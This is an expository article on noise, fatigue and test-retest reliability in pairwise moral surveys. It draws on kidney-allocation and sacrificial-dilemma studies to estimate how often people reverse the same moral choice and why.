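# Noise, fatigue and test-retest reliability in long pairwise moral surveys

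## Pairwise moral surveys and the problem of noisy answers

In a pairwise moral survey, people see two moral options at a time and say which is better, or which is worse. Researchers use these surveys to work out how a person or a population ranks moral concerns. The answers are noisy, meaning that a person who sees the same pair again often picks the other option even though nothing relevant has changed.

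Suppose a respondent compares three everyday wrongs that *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives as examples from a standard set. A boy skips to the front of a line because his friend is an employee. An employee tries to undermine her boss's ideas in front of others. A woman comments out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans. The respondent judges the queue-jumping worse than the undermining, the undermining worse than the insult, and the insult worse than the queue-jumping, so no ranking fits all three answers.

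The respondent's moral views may actually be circular, because each pair draws attention to a different consideration. Or the respondent may have a consistent ranking and have made one mistake. One mistake is enough to create the circle, since reversing any one of the three answers produces a consistent ranking. But each reversal produces a different ranking, so the answers do not show which of them would be the mistake.

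### What respondents see

In one common format, respondents choose between people described by a list of features. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked respondents which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, the first patient was of normal weight, had two elderly dependents, had waited five years, and would gain 25 years of life and be expected to work 10 hours after the transplant. The second was overweight, had one dependent, had waited seven years, and would gain 20 years of life and be expected to work 30 hours. About 63% of the answers favoured the first patient. Each session contained 60 pairs, and respondents took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

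Other surveys describe each act in a single sentence. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) drew pairs from 74 short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked people in the UK and the US which act in each pair was worse. Each respondent judged only six pairs. One pair compared a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work with a man who punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. The descriptions illustrate Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to several separate concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty.

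In the best-known pairwise moral survey, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a website showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and had them click on the outcome they preferred. In one scenario, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions. Each session had 13 scenarios, 12 of them generated at random from a pool of about 26 million.

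The kidney survey and the Moral Machine both use forced choice. Each question offers two options and no way to answer "equal" or "undecided", so every answer counts towards a ranking. The rule goes back to the early days of paired comparison. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone (1927) had 266 students at the University of Chicago compare the seriousness of crimes and told them to underline one in every pair, even if they had to guess.

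The drawback of forced choice is that an answer looks the same whether the respondent had a firm view or none. Respondents to Blumenau and Lauderdale's survey could answer "They are about the same", and did so in 26% of comparisons in the UK and 32% in the US. Under forced choice, each of those ties would have become an apparent preference, and the respondent would have had no reason to give the same answer the next time the pair came up.

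Forced choice can also reveal leanings that people would not endorse. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked how cars should be programmed and gave one randomly chosen group the option of treating both sides equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Guesses would have split evenly, so the forced answers showed a shared leaning, but most people did not want it to become a rule for cars. A steady forced answer is therefore good evidence of a leaning but weaker evidence of a considered moral view.

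### Triads, cycles and the number of pairs

A triad is any three options together with the three pairwise choices among them. Each choice can go two ways, so a triad has eight possible answer patterns. Six of them fit a ranking, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists all six. The other two are preference cycles, in which a respondent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, or makes the opposite choice on all three pairs. Someone who guesses on all three pairs will therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

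Cycles violate transitivity, the requirement that whoever judges A more wrong than B and B more wrong than C also judges A more wrong than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that if a person can compare every two options, and the comparisons are transitive, then some function *u* assigns each option a number so that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when the person judges *x* at least as wrong as *y*. A cycle rules out such a function, because it would require *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A). It then makes no sense to ask how much weight the person gives each option on a single scale of wrongness.

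Checking every triad is enough to tell whether a complete set of forced choices fits a ranking, because any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. They have also compared A with C. If they chose C, then A, B and C form a cycle. If they chose A, then A, C and D form one.

Including every pair makes a survey long. Each of *n* options is paired with *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Wasson and colleagues use seven moral principles (authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, and care for people's feelings and for their bodies), which make 21 pairs and 35 triads. *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* confirms that Thurstone's list had 19 offences. His students compared all 171 pairs.

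| Options | Pairs | Triads | Answers needed at 20 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 moral principles | 21 | 35 | 420 |
| 19 offences | 171 | 969 | 3,420 |
| 74 one-sentence violations | 2,701 | 64,824 | 54,020 |

The numbers in the last column make these surveys long. Respondents in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues took 7.5 to 10 seconds on average to answer each repeated kidney pair. At that pace, 420 answers take about an hour without breaks. Feature lists produce even more pairs. The feature values in that study allow 2,880 different patients and so more than four million pairs, and nobody could answer more than a tiny fraction of them.

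A researcher who assumes that preferences are transitive can rank seven options with at most 13 well-chosen questions, because the answers to some pairs imply the rest. This method can't test whether the preferences are transitive, because it skips the pairs that could have revealed a cycle.

### Three things that "consistency" can mean

Moral answers can be consistent in at least three senses. The first is test-retest reliability, which psychologists use to measure whether a person gives the same answer when a pair is repeated. The second is transitivity, which means that a single ranking fits all of a person's answers to different pairs. The third is agreement, which means that different people give the same answers.

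A person can have any one of these without the others. The table shows invented numbers for three couples who each judged three pairs ten times. Each cell gives the first partner's count, then the second's.

| Respondents | A over B | B over C | C over A | What they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | Reliability only |
| Cara and Dev | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 4 and 6 | Transitivity only |
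| Eve and Finn | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | Agreement only |

Ann and Ben never change an answer, yet each person's answers form a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. Cara and Dev waver equally on every pair, but Cara's more frequent answers fit the ranking A, B, C, and Dev's fit the reverse ranking. Eve and Finn share the same weak leanings, which form a cycle.

Some real people resemble Cara, at least outside morality. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with damage to part of the frontal lobes who chose between artworks, between brands and between gambles. In each category, they saw each of ten pairs 15 times. Their choices varied from one repetition to the next, but every patient's choices fitted a probabilistic model of transitive choice, so unsteady answers need not come from disordered preferences.

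In the kidney data, respondents could answer consistently and still disagree with one another. On one deliberately controversial pair, the answers split 53% to 47%, although the average respondent gave their own more frequent answer about 86% of the time. Most of the split came from disagreement between people who each had a fairly settled view.

When respondents disagree, their pooled answers can be intransitive even if each person's answers are transitive. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory. A cycle in a survey's pooled answers is therefore no evidence that any respondent's moral preferences are circular.

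The formats differ in which kind of consistency they can measure. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same six kidney pairs in every session, so they could measure reliability directly. In their second study, no two of those pairs had a patient in common, so the repeated pairs contain no triads and cannot be used to test transitivity. Surveys that give each person six comparisons from a stock of 74 sentences, or 13 crashes from a pool of millions, provide a good deal of information about populations but very little about whether one person would give the same answers again. Testing transitivity in an individual requires a small set of options and that person's answers to every pair.

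### Why one pass is not enough

Even a complete set of pairs leaves the opening problem unsolved if each pair appears only once. Cara and Eve show how little one pass can reveal. They have the same leanings on two pairs and differ only on the third, where Cara chooses C over A 40% of the time and Eve 60%. Assume that these percentages are their true tendencies and that each answer is independent of the last. The probability that Cara gives a cycle in a single pass, in one direction or the other, is

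0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

For Eve it is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28.

Cara, who has a ranking, and Eve, who does not, produce cycles at nearly the same rate, so a researcher who finds one cycle can infer almost nothing about which of them gave it. Finding no cycle is hardly more informative, since Eve's answers fit some ranking in 72% of passes.

One response is to treat every apparent cycle as a mistake. *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues roughly that moral intuitions are transitive on the whole, so error is the best explanation of any particular exception. This holds even if moral truth itself contains many real cycles, because moral judgement is too imprecise to identify them. The argument is reasonable for a single set of answers, but much less convincing for someone like Ann, who would give the same cycle ten times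 out of ten, because independent errors do not repeat so exactly.

Asking the same question repeatedly gives a proportion instead of a single answer. Regenwetter (2011) introduces the idea with a doctoral student who offers an adviser the same two meeting places 30 times and counts the choices. The count can show whether the adviser leans toward one place, and how strongly, while a single choice shows only where they met that day. A slight leaning still takes many repetitions to detect. Eve has a 40% chance of going against her own tendency if she answers the third pair once, and even if she answers it 20 times, there is about a one in eight chance that most of her answers go against it.

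Respondents may recognise a repeated pair and answer from memory, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues tried to prevent this by swapping the two patients from left to right and shuffling the order of the features. Hundreds of similar questions may also tire or bore respondents, in which case measuring the noise adds to it. And a changed answer may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake.

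Only asking people the same questions repeatedly can show how much of the inconsistency in their moral choices is noise and how much reflects preferences that no ranking fits. The answer also matters for judging language models, which researchers now test for cycles over the same kinds of moral pairs. The answer depends first on how often people choose differently when they face the same moral choice twice.

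## How often people reverse the same moral choice

When a moral choice is closely balanced, people who see it again days or weeks later give the opposite answer about one time in five. When nearly everything favours one side, the rate falls to between one in a hundred and one in ten. These estimates rest mainly on two studies of kidney allocation and one of dilemmas about killing one person to save five. The researchers measured different things, so comparing their published figures takes some arithmetic.

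The kidney studies measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's more frequent answer. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The minimum is 50%, since one of the two answers must account for at least half. The reversal rate is the probability that a person gives opposite answers when shown the same pair twice. It is not the same as 100% minus stability, though the two are easy to confuse.

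### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran their ten-session kidney survey as two studies on Prolific, a paid survey site. Study One described each patient by four features: decades of life gained, child dependants, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis and serious crimes. Each of its six repeated pairs appeared once per session, so a respondent answered each pair at most ten times. Study Two used the five features described earlier, and each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so a respondent answered it at most 20 times.

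The team designed three of the six pairs in each study to be easy and three to be hard. In one easy pair from Study Two, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second would gain five. The first patient had also waited two years longer, had a healthier weight and had two elderly dependants, while the second had none. The second patient's only advantage was working ten more hours a week. Respondents chose the first patient 99.2% of the time.

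Many people dropped out, and the analysis covers only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers requested. That left 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two. The team also discarded any session with a failed attention check, so the results describe fairly patient and careful people.

In Study Two, stability averaged between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the hard ones. Stability on Study One's easy pairs was similar. Only one of its three hard pairs divided people, 59% to 41%, and stability on that pair averaged 89.7%. On each of the other two, about 92% of answers favoured the same patient, and stability was 94% and 95%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18% for instability on controversial pairs, but average instability on the four pairs that divided respondents was only 10% to 14%.

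Respondents varied widely around these averages. On the divisive pair in Study One, 12 of the 19 respondents never changed their answer, while four were less than 70% stable. In Study Two, individual stability on the hard pairs ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 respondents gave the same answer every time to all six pairs, but that is a strict standard. Anyone who attended every session answered repeated pairs 120 times, so someone who departed from their usual choice 1% of the time would have only a 30% chance of a perfect record.

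The samples are small. With 52 people and a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, the average for a hard pair in Study Two has a margin of error of roughly four points. For the divisive pair in Study One, the margin is about seven points.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with many more people. Their analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and took about 22 minutes each. Each session again contained 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so each respondent answered each of them between six and ten times.

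This team described patients by eight features and varied how much the features conflicted. In one of the two simplest pairs, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only ten, but the second was better placed on all seven other features, including waiting time, criminal record and the risk of rejecting the kidney. In two further pairs, each patient was better placed on two features and they were equal on the rest. In one of these, the first patient's advantages were three dependants and a normal weight, and the second's were a clean criminal record and no drinking. In the last two pairs, each patient was better placed on four features.

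Instability, meaning 100% minus response stability, averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the pair. It was lowest for the pairs with a single conflicting feature and significantly higher for the other four. (Keswani and colleagues' formula defines response stability in the usual way. The sentence introducing it calls stability the fraction of answers that deviate from the dominant one, which must be a slip, since that fraction cannot exceed a half.)

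The highest reversal rate in this range is above any in the smaller studies. The patients had more features and the respondents came from a different panel, so it is unclear which made the difference. People reversed their choices more often even on the easy pairs, so a lopsided choice does not guarantee that they will nearly always repeat their answer.

### Dilemmas judged a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, studied a different kind of choice, using six sacrificial dilemmas in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Respondents rated whether the person should act on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" as the midpoint. Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.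 The analysis covers 288 people, 241 of whom also completed a third round a week later.

The table gives the results for the first two rounds. The correlation measures how well a straight line predicts the second ratings from the first, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The last column gives the share of people whose rating crossed the midpoint.

| Dilemma | The proposed act | Correlation | Crossed the midpoint |
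|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 20% |
| Shark | Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 16% |
| Expedition | Kill one hostage so that the rest can escape | 0.66 | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 0.74 | 12% |
| Footbridge | Push a man into the path of a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient to give five others his organs | 0.61 | 8% |

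On average, the correlation was 0.66 and 14% of people crossed the midpoint. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong put it, about one person in seven would test one way one week and a different way the next. Few of these changes were small, and the average was 3.6 points out of a possible six.

Many respondents, not just an erratic few, reversed their choices. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never crossed the midpoint, 33% crossed it once and 21% crossed it more than once. If crossings had been distributed randomly across people, at the rates in the table, about 41% would have had none. The actual distribution is only a little more uneven than that.

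In this study, 46% of people never contradicted themselves, compared with about 10% in the kidney study. But they had only one chance to do so on each dilemma, while the kidney respondents had up to 19 on each pair, so the difference does not show that their views were firmer.

The correlations are harder to interpret than the crossings. The transplant dilemma had the fewest crossings but also one of the lowest correlations. A correlation measures how well the first round predicts who will give higher or lower ratings in the second, so it depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how consistent each person is. If nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, ratings differ little between people, and a few large changes can lower the correlation while most respondents give the same rating twice. Conversely, if everyone moved two points towards "should do it", the correlation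 would be perfect even though many people would have changed sides.

The same questionnaire can also give different test-retest correlations in different samples. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis on the same dilemma data, collected earlier results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, half of which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements. Two research groups had each given the questionnaire to their own sample twice, about a month apart. On the fairness questions, the correlation was 0.68 among students and 0.46 in an older sample.

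An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count their own result as a replication. But Helzer's team averaged each person's yes-or-no answers over five dilemmas and then correlated the averages, which cancels some of the noise in single answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings for each dilemma separately, so their 0.66 suggests somewhat steadier individual answers than Helzer's does.

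For pairwise surveys, the share of people who crossed the midpoint is the more useful figure because it counts opposite verdicts across exactly two presentations, which makes it close to a reversal rate. The main difference from a forced-choice survey is the "Neither" option. Besides the 14% who crossed, about 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, and a forced choice would have made them pick a side both times. If they had guessed whenever they were undecided, about half of them would have reversed, bringing the total to roughly 20%. People who chose "Neither" in both rounds would add a little more. The guessing assumption may be wrong, since people who call themselves undecided sometimes lean the same way each time.

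### From response stability to reversal rate

The kidney results need a conversion before they can stand beside that 20%. Suppose a person chooses their favoured patient with probability *q* each time, independently of earlier answers. Two presentations disagree if the favoured patient wins first and loses second, or loses first and wins second. Each of these sequences has probability *q*(1 − *q*), so

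reversal rate = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Someone who chooses the favoured patient 86% of the time therefore reverses in 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%, of paired presentations. This rate is higher than the 14% instability because either of the two answers can be the unusual one. A person who guesses is 50% stable and reverses half the time. Cara, the invented respondent who chose one option six times out of ten, would reverse 48% of the time, almost as often as someone who guesses.

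It would be a mistake, though, to put a group's average stability into this formula and call the result the group's reversal rate. Imagine that half of the respondents never waver and the other half choose their favoured patient 72% of the time. Average stability is 86%. The steady half never reverses, and the others reverse in 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40%, of cases, so the rate for the whole group is 20% and not 24%. In general, if *q* has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* across people, then

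average reversal rate = 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*s*².

The true reversal rate falls further below the naive rate when people differ more in how consistently they choose. Boerstler and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation for every repeated pair, which is enough to calculate both rates.

| Kidney pairs | Mean stability | Standard deviation, in points | Reversal rate if everyone were alike | Reversal rate allowing for differences |
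|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, divisive pair | 89.7% | 15.1 | 18% | 14% |
| Study Two, first hard pair | 85.8% | 14.1 | 24% | 20% |
| Study Two, second hard pair | 86.4% | 14.4 | 24% | 19% |
| Study Two, third hard pair | 87.9% | 14.5 | 21% | 17% |
| Study Two, easy pairs | 99.0% to 99.6% | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |

The last column is slightly too low for the hard pairs. The formula treats each observed share as the person's true probability, which in effect compares some answers with themselves, and these always match. Removing those comparisons adds one or two percentage points. This brings the reversal rate on the hard pairs in Study Two to about one in five, close to the adjusted figure for sacrificial dilemmas.

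Keswani and colleagues' range of 6 to 20% instability would convert to reversal rates of 11 to 32% if all respondents were equally steady. They were not, so the real rates are lower. The reversal rate for the least stable pair would be about 28% if people differed as much on it as they did on the hard pairs in Study Two. Keswani and colleagues' kidney respondents still probably reversed more often than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's respondents, although the unconverted range of 6 to 20% looks close to the latter study's 8 to 20%.

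Response stability also depends on how many times the researcher asks the same question. A person who guesses will usually choose one option more often by chance, and that option counts as their dominant response. On average, they appear 66% stable after six presentations, 62% after ten and 59% after 20. Studies with fewer repetitions therefore make people with weak preferences look more stable than they are. This affects Keswani and colleagues' study, which used six to ten presentations, more than Study Two. The reversal rate does not have this problem, provided the researcher compares only separate presentations.

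Neither measure depends on the order of the answers, so neither can distinguish a respondent who alternates between two patients for two weeks from one who chooses the first patient throughout the first week and the second patient throughout the second week. Both respondents are 50% stable and have the same average reversal rate over all pairs of presentations, although the first seems to have no settled view and the second seems to have changed their mind once.

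### Minutes, days and years

If people reversed their choices mainly because their views changed gradually, reversals would be rare within a session and become more common as the time between answers grows. Study Two and the larger kidney study could have tested this directly, because each repeated pair appeared twice in every session. Neither team reports how often the two answers within a session agreed.

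The best available comparison comes from political surveys. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published studies in which people choose between two options described by lists of features, much as in the kidney surveys. The options included political candidates, immigrants, housing developments and climate agreements. Respondents made five choices and then saw the first one again, with the two options swapped from left to right. Although only moments had passed, their answers matched 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73% to 81% across the studies. Hardly anyone could have been repeating a remembered answer, because none of the 9,472 respondents across all the team's surveys reported noticing the repetition.

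A mismatch of 23% is already a reversal rate, so it needs no conversion. Clayton and colleagues use the same equation in the opposite direction to work out how often a single answer departs from what the person prefers. A 77% match implies a rate of about 13%. If respondents were all alike, they would choose their favoured option 87% of the time, which is very close to the average stability on the hard kidney pairs.

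In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues repeated the questions after about a week. Choices between two candidates matched 79.5% of the time, so waiting a week produced no more reversals than waiting a few minutes. Differences between the two surveys could hide a small effect of time, but a large effect is unlikely.

The same people also answered ordinary questions about single political issues and party preference, and their answers matched between 87% and 97% of the time after a week. Weighing several features at once therefore seems to produce much of the inconsistency. However, answers to ordinary questions are not always so consistent. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that survey researchers have found for at least 75 years that about a quarter of respondents answer differently when asked the same question twice. Reversing one close moral choice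 in five is therefore not unusual in survey research.

Much longer intervals make little difference. Rehren's thesis also analyses data on 127 people who rated general moral statements three times, for instance that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Between 13% and 20% of ratings crossed the midpoint over the first interval of about two and a half years, depending on the moral concern, and between 10% and 15% did over the second interval of about a year. The rates for the sacrificial dilemmas were similar after a single week.

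Even the small gap between those two intervals may not be an effect of time. In the dilemma study, both intervals lasted a week, yet the average share of people crossing the midpoint fell from 14% in the first to 12% in the second. People may answer more consistently once they have seen a question before. The comparison is also rough because general statements and dilemmas are different tasks. But the reversal rate is already high after minutes and barely higher after years, as one would expect if most reversals are noise.

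However, one result suggests that at least some people were slowly changing how they weighed the features. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each respondent's answers in each session, then checked how often models from different sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement fell as the time between sessions increased, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the footbridge dilemma, raising and lowering the number of lives at stake. Most gave the same verdict throughout, but about a quarter switched at some threshold or gave answers that depended on which numbers they had already seen. The experiment does not measure how often people reverse the same choice, because the question changed each time. Someone could consistently choose to push the man to save a hundred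 people but not to save five.

### Which rate applies to an ordinary pair

The kidney researchers chose their repeated pairs to be easy or hard, so those pairs don't show how often people reverse their choice on a random pair. Boerstler and colleagues studied this indirectly, using the randomly generated pairs that made up most of the 60 in each session and that a respondent saw only once. For each respondent in Study Two, they trained a separate model on each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average.

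Much of this 20% disagreement comes from the models rather than from people reversing their choices, because 60 answers are too few to determine how someone decides. To measure this effect, the team simulated respondents who applied one fixed rule without error to the same pairs the real respondents had seen. Models of the simulated respondents agreed 88.6% of the time, about nine points more than models of the real ones. That gap is good evidence that people were not applying one rule perfectly, but it cannot be converted into a rate at which people reverse single choices.

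In the same analysis, models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than two models of the same person. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the two comparisons used different amounts of training data. Models of different people were each trained on all of a respondent's sessions, while models of the same person were each trained on only one. The extra data would have made the models of different people more precise, which would have tended to raise their agreement.

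Clayton and colleagues found that reliability hardly depended on which features the options had, except in artificial cases, such as those in which one extreme feature decided the choice. If moral choices worked the same way, a single reversal rate of around one in five would apply to most random pairs, and the easy kidney pairs would be exceptions because almost every feature favored the same option. Keswani and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern, because they found significant differences between pairs that a researcher might plausibly put in a survey.

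Pairs of moral principles or one-sentence wrongs have no feature lists, so there is even less reason to assume that reversal rates from the kidney studies apply to them. The simplest check, which Clayton and colleagues recommend for political surveys, is to repeat the first question at the end and count how many people change their answer. This matters because the rate can vary widely with how close the choices are. In a survey that covers all 21 pairs of seven moral principles, a respondent who took it twice would reverse about four answers if every pair were as close as the hard kidney pairs, while most respondents would reverse none if the pairs were all as lopsided as the easy ones in the same study.

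## Error, close calls and changes of mind

A reversal rate measures how often people answer the same question differently, but not why. A respondent who gives a kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Thursday may have made a slip, faced a close call, had no preference, or changed their mind. Only a slip is plainly an error, so the number of reversals due to each cause matters.

### Four reasons for a reversal

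A slip is a mistake unrelated to the merits of the options. In the easy kidney pair described earlier, the first patient would gain 15 more years of life than the second and has the advantage in nearly every other respect. A respondent who chooses the second has probably misread a line or clicked the wrong side of the screen.

In a close call, the respondent leans only slightly one way. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain five more years of life, but the second has waited two years longer. Someone who usually puts years of life first may choose the other patient on a day when the longer wait seems especially unfair. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that tiredness, alcohol and even a smelly bin beside the computer might tip a moral judgement, though they cite conflicting studies on all three.

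When a respondent is indifferent between two options, a forced choice produces an answer that is close to random. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and had each explain three choices, two of them on hard pairs from the earlier survey. On one pair, an interviewee felt that the "positives and negatives cancel each other out" and chose the patient who had waited longest. Another, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose by years of life gained. The two tie-breakers led to different patients, so anyone who used one on the first test and the other on the retest would reverse their choice.

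People also change their views. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinion about a feature while explaining themselves, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. One interviewee had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but began to count them as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. Someone who keeps to such a change will answer some later pairs differently. But the interviewers were asking for reasons, which surveys rarely do, so people clicking through 60 pairs may rethink their views much less often.

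### Two models of a wavering answer

The simplest model of slips assumes that a respondent has a fixed preference on every pair and goes against it with probability *e*. The earlier formula then gives a reversal rate of 2*e*(1 − *e*). Since slips have nothing to do with the options, *e* should be the same for every pair. But in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, respondents departed from their usual choice in at most 1% of answers on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% on the hard ones, so a single error rate cannot account for both. If slips are equally common on easy and hard pairs, they explain about one percentage point of the instability on a hard pair.

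A model of close calls has to let the error depend on the options. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score *s*. The log-odds of choosing A, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, equal the difference between the scores:

ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = *s*(A) − *s*(B).

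In the kidney studies, a patient's score is the sum of their features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the respondent cares about it. Suppose a respondent gives 0.3 points for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each dependant and 0.1 for each year of waiting, and ignores everything else. In the hard pair described above, the first patient also has one more dependant, so leads by 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.8 points. The model predicts that the respondent will choose this patient 86% of the time. In the easy pair, the first patient also has two more dependants and has waited two years longer. The lead is 4.5 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 5.7 points, and the predicted figure is 99.7%. With these invented weights, the model comes close to the average stability on both pairs without assuming any slips.

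When two patients' scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either, so it treats indifference as the closest possible call. The kidney data still limit how many respondents could have been guessing. Someone who guesses will appear about 59% stable after 20 presentations, so an average of 86% could arise if a third of respondents guessed and everyone else never wavered. But that mixture would give a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and the study found 14 on each hard pair. Many respondents must therefore have had a leaning that they usually but not always followed.

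A person may also lack a leaning because they find the patients hard to compare, which is different from judging them equal. If they judge the patients equal, an extra year of life for one should settle the choice, but it may not settle it for someone who cannot weigh a longer life against a longer wait. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment, on choices without risk, that aimed to separate strict preference, indifference and indecision. Participants could select several options at once, and the experiment compared forced with free choice. The kidney surveys allowed only one answer, so they cannot separate indifference from indecision.

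### How much closeness explains

Boerstler and colleagues tested the close-call explanation by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each respondent's answers and calculating the gap between the two patients' scores in each repeated pair. On the hard pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers. The correlation was 0.43, or 0.54 when calculated from ranks. On the easy pairs, almost everyone was perfectly stable, so there was little variation to explain.

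A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in stability, but the test probably understates the role of closeness because the team rescaled every respondent's weights to the same overall size. In a Bradley-Terry model, someone whose weights are all twice as large has gaps twice as large and answers more consistently. Rescaling removes this difference between people.

Another feature of the test works in the opposite direction, because the team fitted the weights to all of a respondent's answers, including those on the repeated pairs. Someone who always chose the same patient in a hard pair would tend to get weights that favoured that patient, which builds in some of the correlation. In the larger kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and still found that stability was significantly lower when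 the scores were closer.

The number of differing features explains much less. The patients in one easy pair differed on all five features, as they did in the three hard pairs, yet people answered the easy pair far more consistently. Having more to read did not make them inconsistent when nearly all the differences favored the same patient. In the first study, answers were less stable for pairs with three differing features than for pairs with four. Boerstler and colleagues had only a few pairs to compare, so they could have missed a small effect.

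The second study also let respondents correct slips before their answers entered the data. After each choice, a window named the patient who would receive the kidney and offered the buttons "Yes, continue" and "No, go back". People went back in under 2% of trials on every repeated pair, including the hard ones, so wrong clicks were rare. The button would not help someone who had misread a feature and still believed the answer was right, and after several hundred pairs some people may have confirmed their choices automatically.

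Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how difficult people find the choice and how many features they use. The association is real, but it is not evidence against noise, because the noise in a Bradley-Terry model would also produce a link between difficulty and instability. Each answer in that model is random, and the less favoured patient is chosen more often when the two patients' scores are closer.

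### What a change of mind would look like

Repeated answers can reveal a change of mind if researchers keep them in order. The table shows invented answers from four respondents who each saw the same pair ten times.

| Cause | Ten answers in order |
|---|---|
| Slip | A A A A A A B A A A |
| Close call | A A B A A A A B A A |
| Indifference | A B B A B A A B B A |
| Change of mind | A A A A A B B B B B |

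Slips and close calls look much the same in repeated answers to one pair, and researchers could tell them apart only by comparing answers to other pairs. A change of mind is easier to recognize because the answers switch once and stay switched. Only two of the 252 possible orders of five As and five Bs contain a single switch, so someone guessing would rarely produce one. The evidence weakens quickly as the switch moves toward the end. Nine As followed by a B could be a new conviction or a slip, and the researcher would have to ask again.

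Asking the same question three times lets researchers check whether people who changed sides return to their original answer. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemma study, people who had crossed the midpoint of the rating scale between the first two rounds had 4.94 times the odds of crossing it in the third round, compared with people who had not. For rating changes of any size, the odds were 3.11 times as high. The researchers conclude that changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had revised their views for good reasons.

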